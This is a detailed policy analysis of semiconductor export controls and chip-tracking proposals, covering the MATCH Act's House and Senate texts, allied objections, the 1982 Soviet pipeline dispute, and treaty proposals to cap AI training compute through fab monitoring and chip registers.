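Some advocates of international limits on AI nevertheless want to trace chip inputs worldwide. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Pause Button" for AI training, and part of it is a register of critical goods under an international body. They sort the goods into three groups:

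| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Core manufacturing and design tools | EUV machines, design software, ion implanters, inspection tools, Zeiss lenses, Cymer lasers |
| Critical components and consumables | Photomasks, process gases, photoresists, quartz parts for process chambers |
| Advanced packaging equipment | Bonding machines, equipment for making HBM |

Companies would have to declare transfers of registered goods. Physical parts would carry barcodes or radio tags, and inspectors would visit suppliers and fabs. Firms caught hiding transfers could lose access to the registered goods. A second register would record how many AI chips each factory made and who bought them. Each chip would also get a cryptographic identifier, and a central database would log its owners, location and declared use.

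Al Ramiah and colleagues call the conflict minerals rule a "useful precedent" for tracking components. The precedent is discouraging, because many companies still could not name the source of their minerals after nearly a decade. But some of the goods the paper lists are easier to trace than minerals. Smelting mixes minerals from different sources, whereas an EUV machine remains a single identifiable item, and ASML already knows where all of its machines are.

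Tags suit large, durable items with few owners. They do not work for design software, which users can copy, and they do not help much with process gases and photoresists, because the tag stays on the container after the material is used. Inspectors could instead compare the amount of photoresist a fab bought with the number of wafers it reported making. This check would be rough because consumption varies with the product, but it might reveal a large hidden production line.

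Finished chips fall in between. They are discrete objects from a handful of factories, but companies make millions of them a year, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that they are easy to carry. If manufacturers sell five million AI chips a year and each changes hands three times, the database has to record 15 million transfers. Even if 99% of the entries are correct, 150,000 will be wrong each year, and investigators would have to find the smuggled chips among the typing errors. An inspector in a data centre can at least use the identifiers to check the chips in the racks against the register and correct it, whereas a manufacturer has no such way to check the tin in its solder.

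Some mineral schemes put ore from approved mines into tagged bags, but a tag doesn't prove where the ore came from. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as coming from approved ones. Storing the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, would not have prevented this, because the entries would have been false when they were recorded.

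Physical evidence is more reliable. For gold, a refiner and a Swiss university have developed a test that compares the metal's composition with samples from the mine it supposedly came from. TechInsights' teardowns of Huawei's processors similarly examined the chips themselves for evidence of their origin. Such tests are too slow and expensive to run on every shipment, but suppliers who know that some samples will be tested have more reason to keep honest records.

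### Checking at the narrow points

The most successful part of the conflict minerals system is the auditing of smelters and refiners, which involves almost no tracing. GAO describes these plants as a "choke point" because only a limited number in the world process the minerals. In an audit programme, independent auditors check how a smelter buys its ore, and the programme publishes a list of those that pass. In 2023, 79% of the filing companies used data from such programmes. If every smelter passed, a phone maker would not need to know which one had supplied its tin.

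The weakness of this approach is that smelters can leave it. Some told customers that they had no need to take part, because the SEC rule does not apply to many of their direct buyers. As long as some smelters stay out, manufacturers must again send questionnaires through every tier to find out whether their metal came from one of them. The European Union's rule, in force since January 2021, puts its duties on companies that import the metals. These importers are often closer to the smelter than the makers of finished goods are.

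Governments could make such checks compulsory for chip inputs. For lithography optics, lithography lasers and HBM, they would have to supervise very few firms. A lithography laser normally goes from its maker to a toolmaker and then to a fab. If three records are each 99% accurate, the whole trail has a 97% chance of being correct, and an inspector can confirm it by looking at the laser. The foundry rule applies the same idea to processors by using approved packagers.

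Auditing a laser maker would show who bought its lasers. It would not stop a buyer from reselling one, so the toolmaker and the fab would still need inspections, and Chinese fabs are unlikely to welcome them. But the laser maker would have few customers and could refuse spare parts to any customer that could not account for a laser.

Vacuum pumps and valves have no equivalent of the smelter, because too many firms make, resell and use them. A register of pumps would collect millions of entries for pumps used in freeze-dryers and food processing to find the few that ended up in etching machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues omit general-purpose pumps from their examples of goods to track, and a workable register would have to exclude them too.

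## The MATCH Act: making allies adopt the same controls

So few firms make lithography lasers and optics that governments could audit them all, but several are in Germany and Japan, where American officials have little authority. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American limits and extend US law to the companies of any government that missed it. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with members of both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 13 April. By December the act was part of the annual defence bill.

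The bill would block sales of certain products to anyone in China and sales of nearly all products to certain Chinese buyers. Both limits would apply to companies in allied countries, which can now often sell listed Chinese fabs products that their American competitors cannot.

### Listing what China cannot make

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give BIS and the State Department 60 days to list the chipmaking tools and components that neither China nor any other "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's.

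The bill calls this "identifying chokepoints", but its test is looser than Khan's. Khan looked for products with few suppliers, high costs and know-how that is hard to copy. Under the House bill, a part made by fifty firms in a dozen countries could count as a chokepoint if no Chinese firm makes a comparable one.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines "high volume" and "comparable", which the House text leaves undefined. High volume means enough production to meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern. If their fabs buy 400 machines of some type a year, their toolmakers must make at least 300. A Chinese tool is comparable if makers of advanced chips outside those countries, such as TSMC or Samsung, are indifferent between it and the market leader's tool, or prefer it, considering cost, speed, reliability, precision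 and anything else relevant.

This standard is demanding. A Chinese machine that SMIC uses every day would fail it if Samsung preferred to buy from Lam Research. Samsung might also avoid a Chinese machine for fear of trouble with the US government, and the foreign equivalent would then stay on the list for reasons unrelated to quality.

Both bills apply the test as of the day the law is enacted. Read literally, they would keep a foreign product on the list even if a Chinese company matched it two years later. The controls would then shut foreign suppliers out of the Chinese market even though China no longer needed their product. Under the February 2026 letter's approach of controlling only what China cannot make, officials could lift the control at that point.

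Some products go on the list without any test:

- everything that already needs a licence for the whole of China
- all immersion DUV machines, which the House bill covers "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics"
- tools for making the vertical connections through stacked chips, which HBM needs
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- cobalt deposition tools.

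The bills also presume that the tools BIS now withholds only from particular fabs belong on the list, unless officials find otherwise. This is close to McGuire's narrower 2025 proposal.

### The buyers that would lose almost everything

The bill singles out certain buyers, which it calls "covered facilities". In the House version, these include any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. They also include any facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, regardless of what the facility makes. An SMIC fab that makes only 28 nm car chips is therefore a covered facility.

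Sister companies are also covered, which addresses a weakness of the suspended affiliates rule. SwaySure, PST and PXW share an owner with the toolmaker SiCarrier, so all three fabs would be covered without BIS having to list them. The House bill also covers any facility that one of these companies has ever owned, so a facility sold the way Huawei sold Honor would remain off limits.

The definition also covers companies that have a joint venture, a technology transfer agreement or "other similar type of arrangement" with any of those companies. If a European chipmaker shares a manufacturing process with Hua Hong, the chipmaker's fabs in Europe could become covered facilities on a literal reading of the House text, because this part of the definition is not limited to China. The Senate bill avoids most of this problem by applying its restrictions only to covered facilities in countries of concern.

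Officials would have to refuse licences for servicing at covered facilities. Servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The country-wide controls also cover servicing, so ASML could not service an immersion machine at a Chinese-owned fab even if it had no connection with SMIC or Huawei.

Fabs that already exist when the law is enacted are exempt from the country-wide controls if their owner and its ultimate parent are headquartered outside the countries of concern. The Chinese fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC should all qualify. The exemption ends if a Chinese company buys the fab, and it does not extend to new fabs. An exempt fab could also lose its protection through its owner's partnerships. If Samsung signed a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, for example, the House definition could make its Xi'an fab a covered facility.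 Foreign chipmakers would therefore have good reason to avoid partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

### 150 days to match

The House bill sets this timetable:

| Days after enactment | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with allied governments |
| 60 | Send Congress the list of tools, parts and covered facilities |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and possible incentives |
| 150 | Issue the rules for American goods, and either certify that all allied suppliers have matched them or name those that have not |
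| 180 | Certify that all covered exports need an American or allied licence |
| 240 | Latest date for the day-150 duties if officials grant the one extension |

Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, they need the agreement of the departments of Defense and Energy, and they must certify that the ally is taking concrete steps to adopt equivalent controls. They must also tell Congress what they have done to stop China from stockpiling tools in the meantime.

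Each product on the list can add another government that has to act. An "allied supplier country" is any country outside the countries of concern that produces a covered tool, and the definition of a covered tool includes components. If Zeiss's optics are on the list, for example, Germany has to act along with the Netherlands and Japan. Under the House bill, a single holdout would prevent officials from certifying that the allies had matched the controls.

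BIS would then have to extend US controls to tools and parts from the countries that had not acted. It could claim jurisdiction over a foreign tool directly, or it could forbid the use of essential American components in tools for China. The House bill lets BIS claim jurisdiction over a foreign product if any of the following is true:

- It contains any controlled American content at all, so the de minimis threshold is 0%.
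- It is the direct product of controlled American technology or software, or comes from a plant that is.
- It contains a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment.

The presumption about chips lets officials avoid the tracing problem that many companies could not solve under the conflict minerals rule. If a Japanese pump had a controller with a $3 chip in it, BIS would not have to find out which fab made the chip or which tools that fab used. Like the chip test in the December 2024 rule, the presumption gives BIS jurisdiction over almost every machine.

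If an ally later adopts matching controls, officials can lift the American ones for its exports. If the ally then weakens its controls, officials must restore the American ones within 60 days.

### An immersion machine, an etching tool and a pump

ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV machine, is on the list because the bill names all immersion machines. Officials would not need to consider what Chinese firms can make, so Shanghai Aishengna's reported production of immersion machines would not affect the listing. Chinese-owned fabs, including those that make only ordinary 28 nm chips, could not buy an NXT:1980i, but Samsung could still buy one for its fab in Xi'an.

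Suppose Chinese toolmakers produce a high-quality etching machine of an ordinary type, and demand is 400 machines. Under the Senate bill, officials would first check whether production meets 75% of demand. If the toolmakers produce 250 machines, or 62.5% of demand, the foreign version would stay on the list however good the Chinese machine is. If they produce 300, officials would then judge quality by asking whether TSMC or Samsung would willingly use the machine. If so, American and allied toolmakers could sell their versions in China, unless the machine is a type the bill names, such as a cryogenic etcher.

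They still could not sell it to SMIC or Hua Hong, because covered facilities lose access to everything US rules can reach, whether or not China makes it well. The only customers left would be Chinese fabs with no forbidden connections, such as an independent maker of simple power chips.

The MATCH Act covers components of chipmaking tools but does not define "component" or use the "specially designed" test, which now exempts many ordinary parts. A standard vacuum pump might therefore count as a component because some toolmakers use it. It could then be listed unless Chinese firms make plenty of comparable pumps. If it were listed, officials would have to refuse a licence to send one to any Chinese buyer, including a drug factory. They could prevent this by writing narrow entries, such as one that covers only pumps that can handle the corrosive gases used in etching.

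A pump bound for the toolmaker NAURA is a simpler case, because all Chinese toolmakers' plants are covered facilities. Officials would therefore refuse a licence for an American pump. If Japan had not matched the controls, they would also refuse a licence for a Japanese pump with an American part or a presumed American connection. That would close the current gap for general-purpose Japanese pumps.

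| Sale from a country that has not matched US controls | To SMIC or NAURA | To a Chinese company with no link to a covered one |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machine | Refused | Refused |
| Ordinary etching tool that China makes well and in volume | Refused | Allowed |
| General-purpose pump that China makes well and in volume | Refused | Allowed |

For ordinary parts such as pumps, the list of buyers would therefore matter more than the list of products, but the bill provides no new way to check where the pumps go.

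### Differences between the House and Senate bills

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production that takes a product off the list | "High volume" | 75% of demand from countries of concern |
| American content that brings in a foreign product | Any controlled content | Any content |
| When US rules extend to an ally's goods | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched | After officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed |
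| What the 90-day extension delays | Rules for American goods and the decision on allies | Only the decision on allies |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The third row matters most. The House bill extends US rules abroad by default, while the Senate bill first requires officials to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with a particular ally and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could delay that certification. Neither bill sets a separate date for issuing the extraterritorial rules, although both require a report at 180 days certifying that the necessary licences are in place.

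For American toolmakers, the extension clause may be more important. If officials used the Senate version, American companies could face new restrictions for up to 90 days while Dutch and Japanese competitors kept selling.

The House's five-year limit would force Congress to review whether the controls had worked. But chipmaking tools last much longer than five years, and Chinese buyers could plan to resume imports in 2032. A permanent law would remove that option but make the frozen list harder to justify, since products that China had learned to make could stay on it indefinitely.

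### The defence bill

Sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and which therefore carries many unrelated measures. In July 2026 the MATCH Act went into a package of amendments with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to a report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), which released the final negotiated text on 8 December.

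Until that day it was unclear whether the MATCH Act would survive. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad and said it might slip to the following year if Congress could not amend it in time. The negotiators amended it and kept it in the defense bill. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report that McGuire said the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can now sell to China.

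Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the text names ASML's immersion DUV machines and advanced equipment for hybrid and thermocompression bonding, among other tools. The Commerce Department would still have 150 days to issue rules, and US controls would still extend to equipment from allies that did not adopt the same controls. Existing foreign-owned fabs keep their exemption. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the negotiated text also presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs.

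The April bills did not name bonding machines, which manufacturers use to stack memory chips into HBM and to join processors together. Adding them may affect Chinese AI sooner than the ban on immersion machines, because HBM is the tighter limit on Huawei's output. It also adds South Korea to the governments whose companies the law affects, since South Korean firms make thermocompression bonders.

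The same defence bill would require officials to refuse licences for AI chips above a set performance level, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Less powerful restricted chips could still go to China in volumes up to half of what American customers received.

By 9 December neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text. The House could vote that week, and the Senate and the president would then have to approve it. If Trump signed it at the end of the month, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027.

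### Supporters and opponents

According to Senate Democrats, Senator Ricketts argues that Beijing "easily bypasses" rules on named companies through front companies, and that having stricter rules at home than in allied countries puts American companies last. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, told MeriTalk that the bill would steer the next decade of chipmaking growth and jobs to the United States and its allies.

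The commercial half of this argument applies to etching and deposition tools, where American firms have Japanese rivals, but hardly to lithography.

American toolmakers would benefit if the bill held their foreign rivals to the same rules, but it would also close off customers they still have. The House bill, for example, would cut off all of Hua Hong, not just the two sites in the Commerce Department's April letters. If a foreign government found a way to keep its own companies selling, American firms would have given up that business for nothing. The July report found significant opposition in the tech industry to all three chip bills.

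ASML has the most to lose from the clause on immersion machines. It has called American restrictions on DUV sales counterproductive, arguing that cutting China off encourages Chinese companies to build their own machines.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may sell to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it called the bill's reach over these sales unacceptable between partners. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) adds that it also cited the economic risk. Trade minister Sjoerdsma and prime minister Jetten promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. The Dutch government has already blocked sales of EUV machines and the best immersion machines, so it evidently accepts that some sales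 are dangerous. It might also accept a limit on the NXT:1980i if it could present the decision as its own, and the House bill leaves room for that by accepting allied measures with "the same practical effect".

Japan has more companies at risk than the Netherlands, including Nikon, Tokyo Electron and the many firms that supply parts to Chinese toolmakers. But a joint deadline would reassure the Japanese government that Dutch and American companies could not take the orders Japanese firms gave up.

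Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. China objected in July, when the chip measures were added to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could also retaliate. Its suspended rule on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths could return on 10 January 2027, and a 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them, so a Dutch company that complied with the US controls could be sued in Shanghai.

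The bill's supporters and the Europeans disagree partly about why allies have held back. If each allied government accepts the danger but fears losing business to the others, a common deadline could solve the problem for all of them. If these governments think older machines pose little danger, they will resent a deadline and comply as narrowly as they can.

### Whether allies could match the controls in time

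A government that wanted to comply would need the legal power to do so. The European Union has a common control list for dual-use goods, but Article 9 of its 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used this power for its 2023 rule on lithography machines. Japan's trade ministry can add products to its control list by order under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

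These powers suit a list of machines, but 150 days is short even for that. The three governments reached their informal agreement in late January 2023. Japan's rules took effect nearly 180 days later, on 23 July, and the Dutch rules more than 210 days later, on 1 September. Both would have missed the bill's basic deadline and met the extended one. Japan and the Netherlands had also already agreed to act when that period began, whereas the MATCH Act's deadline would start running with the Dutch government opposed.

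The ban on selling almost anything to covered facilities is much harder for allies to match. European and Japanese law mostly controls listed goods. Officials can also block unlisted goods over concerns about military or weapons-related uses, but that power does not easily extend to a blanket ban on selling ordinary pumps to NAURA. Servicing is also hard to restrict. The Netherlands can require licenses for the spare parts and software that engineers need, which might have much the same effect as a servicing ban, but a general ban on technical help at civilian fabs would probably require new legislation.

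Even a willing ally whose parliament worked at normal speed might therefore miss the deadline for the covered facilities. The House bill would then extend US rules to that ally's companies.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried to impose its export controls on European companies before, in a dispute over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The pipeline's compressor stations needed turbines, which European manufacturers were building around rotors from General Electric.

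In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. Allied governments refused to accept it:

- Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies to comply.
- France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its compressors.
- West Germany and Italy supported their companies in fulfilling their contracts.
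- A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union, and held that the United States had no basis in international law for its claim.

Washington responded by denying American goods to the companies that shipped, and within weeks it narrowed those penalties to oil and gas equipment. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, citing an allied agreement to review trade with the Soviet Union, though France said it had not joined the agreement. By 1984, the new pipeline was carrying Siberian gas to Western Europe.

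The dispute suggests that allies can defeat an extraterritorial control if they are willing to order their companies to break it. They have since gained more tools to resist such controls. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws named in its annex, and the European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU impose tariffs and other countermeasures on a country that uses trade to force a policy on a member state.

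But European companies today fear American penalties more than their predecessors did. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the Blocking Statute to protect trade with Iran, but large companies such as Total still left. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. After BIS claimed jurisdiction over the NXT:1980i in 2023, the Dutch government did not order ASML to defy the rule. A year later it introduced its own licensing, which returned the decisions to the Dutch government.

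American components also provide stronger leverage than they did in 1982. European turbine makers could then ship machines with rotors General Electric had already delivered, and the French company Alsthom had a licence to make more. ASML, by contrast, keeps needing new American parts, including Cymer's light sources. A ban on putting those parts in machines for China would operate on American soil, where no European law could overrule it. The ban would be weaker for immersion machines unless Japan joined in.

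Washington would find it hard to use the most severe penalty, though. Cutting ASML off from American goods would stop production of the EUV machines that TSMC, Intel and, through them, Nvidia depend on. In 1982 Reagan's officials softened their penalties even against companies that mattered far less to the American economy. Europeans also resented having to give up turbine sales to the Soviet Union while American farmers sold it grain. The Dutch can now make a similar complaint about fairness, because Washington has licensed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue.

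ASML would probably obey the law on new immersion machines whatever the Dutch government said, because it has too much to lose in the United States. But BIS may never learn of sales by a small Japanese valve maker with no American customers, and a threat to cut that firm off from American goods may not worry it much. Controlling such firms would depend on the Japanese government's help, which could be harder to get if the law antagonised Tokyo.

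## Using the chip supply chain to limit AI development worldwide

The MATCH Act and earlier rules are meant to hold back China. Some AI safety researchers want hardware controls so that governments can limit the most advanced AI everywhere, including at American companies. They fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control. Developers need thousands of AI chips to train such systems, and governments can find and count chips more easily than they can police ideas or software.

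One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspectors, and governments would have 120 days to find and move the chips. Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the fab onwards, and governments would halt production at any fab they could not track.

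A worldwide limit on AI development requires knowing where the chips are in every country, because a hidden data centre would break the limit even if it were in a friendly country. An export control can hurt China without that knowledge of the rest of the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of a worldwide limit into keeping known data centres within the rules, getting all new chips into known data centres, and finding the chips that are already hidden. Of the eight proposals it compares, seven include a register of chip locations and six track chip production, but only two include export controls on fab equipment.

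### Counting chips where companies make them

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few plants make them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "Pause Button" paper, proposes registering chip inputs, from EUV machines to photoresists, and limiting how many AI chips the world makes. Al Ramiah and colleagues assembled the plan from earlier proposals and considered who would set each rule, how they would enforce it and how anyone could check compliance. Governments would allocate production quotas and license manufacturers to fill them, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. One penalty for exceeding a quota, which could apply to a company in any country, would be losing access to lithography machines or design software.

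The paper also cites OPEC's oil quotas, a less encouraging model because OPEC members have often pumped more than they agreed to. It acknowledges that the plan depends on political will, international cooperation and technical safeguards that do not yet exist.

A fab could cheat on a quota by reporting good dies as scrap. Suppose it makes 600,000 large AI dies a month and 75% of them work. If it reports a yield of 72%, which would not look odd to an inspector, it can divert 18,000 working dies a month. But if each processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, somebody also has to hide 144,000 stacks. Inspectors could therefore compare the records of fabs, memory makers and packagers. They would also have to monitor the scrap. The draft treaty treats defective chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

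Records of tool sales would help find undeclared fabs. Tracking a few kinds of machine that every advanced fab needs would be enough for this purpose.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the literature since 2022 and rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. It rates monitoring fabs and restricting chipmaking equipment as deployable now. It rates a full system of production controls as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

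Most of the other measures a treaty would need are much less developed. Meters built into chips to count their operations, for example, could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Upstream controls and physical inspections are the main exceptions, so they appeal to anyone who wants a treaty soon.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic about some of the same measures. They give high readiness ratings to watching for new fabs and verifying that a fab has shut down, but only medium ratings to equipment controls and fab inspections. The experience with immersion machines supports the lower rating for equipment, because governments restricted them only after Chinese fabs had bought hundreds. Ansari acknowledges having assigned ratings alone, based on published work and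 without a panel of experts, and not having considered who would support or oppose each measure.

Verifying that a fab has closed is easier than verifying that it makes only permitted chips, because satellite images and electricity use can show that it has stopped. Barnett and colleagues therefore describe a moratorium on new AI chips, which rival states could check without examining what each existing chip was doing. But AI chips take up only a small share of the most advanced processor output, so closing the fabs would also stop the production of phone and PC processors. If the fabs stayed open for those, inspectors would have to check inside what they were making. Closing the lines for HBM and advanced packaging would affect other products less, since AI chips use most of that capacity.

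### Keeping the supply chain narrow

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. It takes the draft treaty as its model and lists 15 developments that could make the treaty unworkable. For each one, Barnett considers which others it would cause or worsen and how hard it would be to reverse. Losing track of chip production would be difficult to reverse, while progress in algorithms would be almost impossible to reverse because researchers would still know the methods.

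Barnett considers the concentration of the chip industry an asset that governments should preserve, although it is usually described as a danger because an earthquake or a war in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply. Barnett recommends that governments send chipmaking tools only to places that are likely to comply with verification later, and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Neither step would halt AI development now.

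Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so the paper recommends acting early. That is reasonable if the measures impose little burden, but it gives a government no way to tell whether the tenth advanced fab or the fiftieth would be the one that mattered. Ansari's dates are also uncertain. The industry's concentration erodes enough to end this leverage by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one, but neither date comes from a forecasting model.

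### The comparison with uranium enrichment

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, so a country needs an enrichment plant to concentrate it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares enrichment with AI training because both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments may be able to regulate. Nuclear rules focus on enrichment because it largely determines "breakout time", the least time a state would need to make enough material for one weapon. The number of chips a state holds similarly limits how soon it could finish a forbidden training run.

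Several features of nuclear control also apply to chips. Both industries need expensive plants that few suppliers can equip, and inspectors can measure what the plants produce. Inspections need not cost much. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that interruptions from international nuclear inspections cost about 0.002% of world output, assuming each plant loses two days of production a year.

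Nuclear export rules even cover some pumps and valves, including types that resist the corrosive gas used in enrichment. Pakistan still built centrifuges using stolen European designs and parts bought from many Western firms. Copying an EUV machine this way would be much harder because a simple centrifuge has only about a hundred different components, far fewer than an EUV machine.

The comparison between chips and enriched uranium is weakest on ordinary uses. Enrichment plants make little besides reactor fuel, and an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to around 5%, which is typical of a power station, or around 90%, which is typical of a bomb. No similar measurement exists for a chip, because the same processor can train a banned model one week and run a hospital's image software the next. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is more like enriched uranium than processors are, because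 so much of it goes to AI, but counting HBM would miss AI chips that use slower memory, including many of Huawei's.

Uranium is also easier to detect than chips. Inspectors can find traces of it by swabbing a wall, but a chip leaves no such trace in a building it has passed through. And once a trained model is released, anyone with a copy can run it and copy it again, which has no equivalent in nuclear technology.

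The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is stable. International inspectors have for decades used 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a state might make a bomb.

### Chips already in use

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not locate the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of them to an owner, but that does not establish where they are, and its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

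Small data centres are hard to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In the study behind these estimates, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one study for the 10-megawatt limit and that intelligence agencies may do better.

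How much a small hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. The proposals differ a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty to 10²⁵ in the Pause Button paper and 10²⁷ in two others. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach each limit, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers:

| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
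|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break the strictest limit in under two weeks. The loosest limit is much easier to enforce, but it allows training runs a thousand times as large. Methods for training one model across distant sites make enforcement harder, because several small hidden clusters could work together.

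Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are responding to people who think old chips will soon matter little because the industry makes so many new and faster ones. Scher and colleagues are right, but tracking new production would still help, because it would stop the hidden stock from growing and make it hard for its owners to replace chips that failed.

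### More efficient algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years at the lower rate, or in just over one year at the higher rate. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and the draft treaty would let anyone own that many without inspection.

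Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips, which would be harder to find each year. Counting output at fabs would still work, since it does not depend on the size of the buyer's cluster.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The chip limit thus depends heavily on measures that go far beyond controlling hardware.

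This approach also depends on humans doing the AI research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI could do the work itself, and AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies. The draft treaty aimed to stop progress before that point. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor how people use even small clusters. Upstream controls can limit how many copies of a trained model run at once, but they cannot remove the model.

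### Who would control the chips, and who would go without

A body that could decide who makes and receives AI chips would have great power. Ansari warns that established companies might capture it and authoritarian governments might abuse it. The draft treaty gives most authority to an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. Many people who doubt that such a system is close will not be convinced. A better reply, at least for supply chain controls, is that counting chips at a factory reveals nothing about what ordinary users do with them. The measures most open to abuse come later, when inspectors examine training data or officials can switch chips off remotely.

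Poorer countries also object to being shut out of decisions about AI. Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) held a two-day workshop in Europe with experts from universities, industry and government. In *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, they concluded that the cost of entering the chip industry and the effects of export controls already exclude smaller economies from these decisions. Following Barnett's advice to keep the supply chain concentrated would make this exclusion deliberate.

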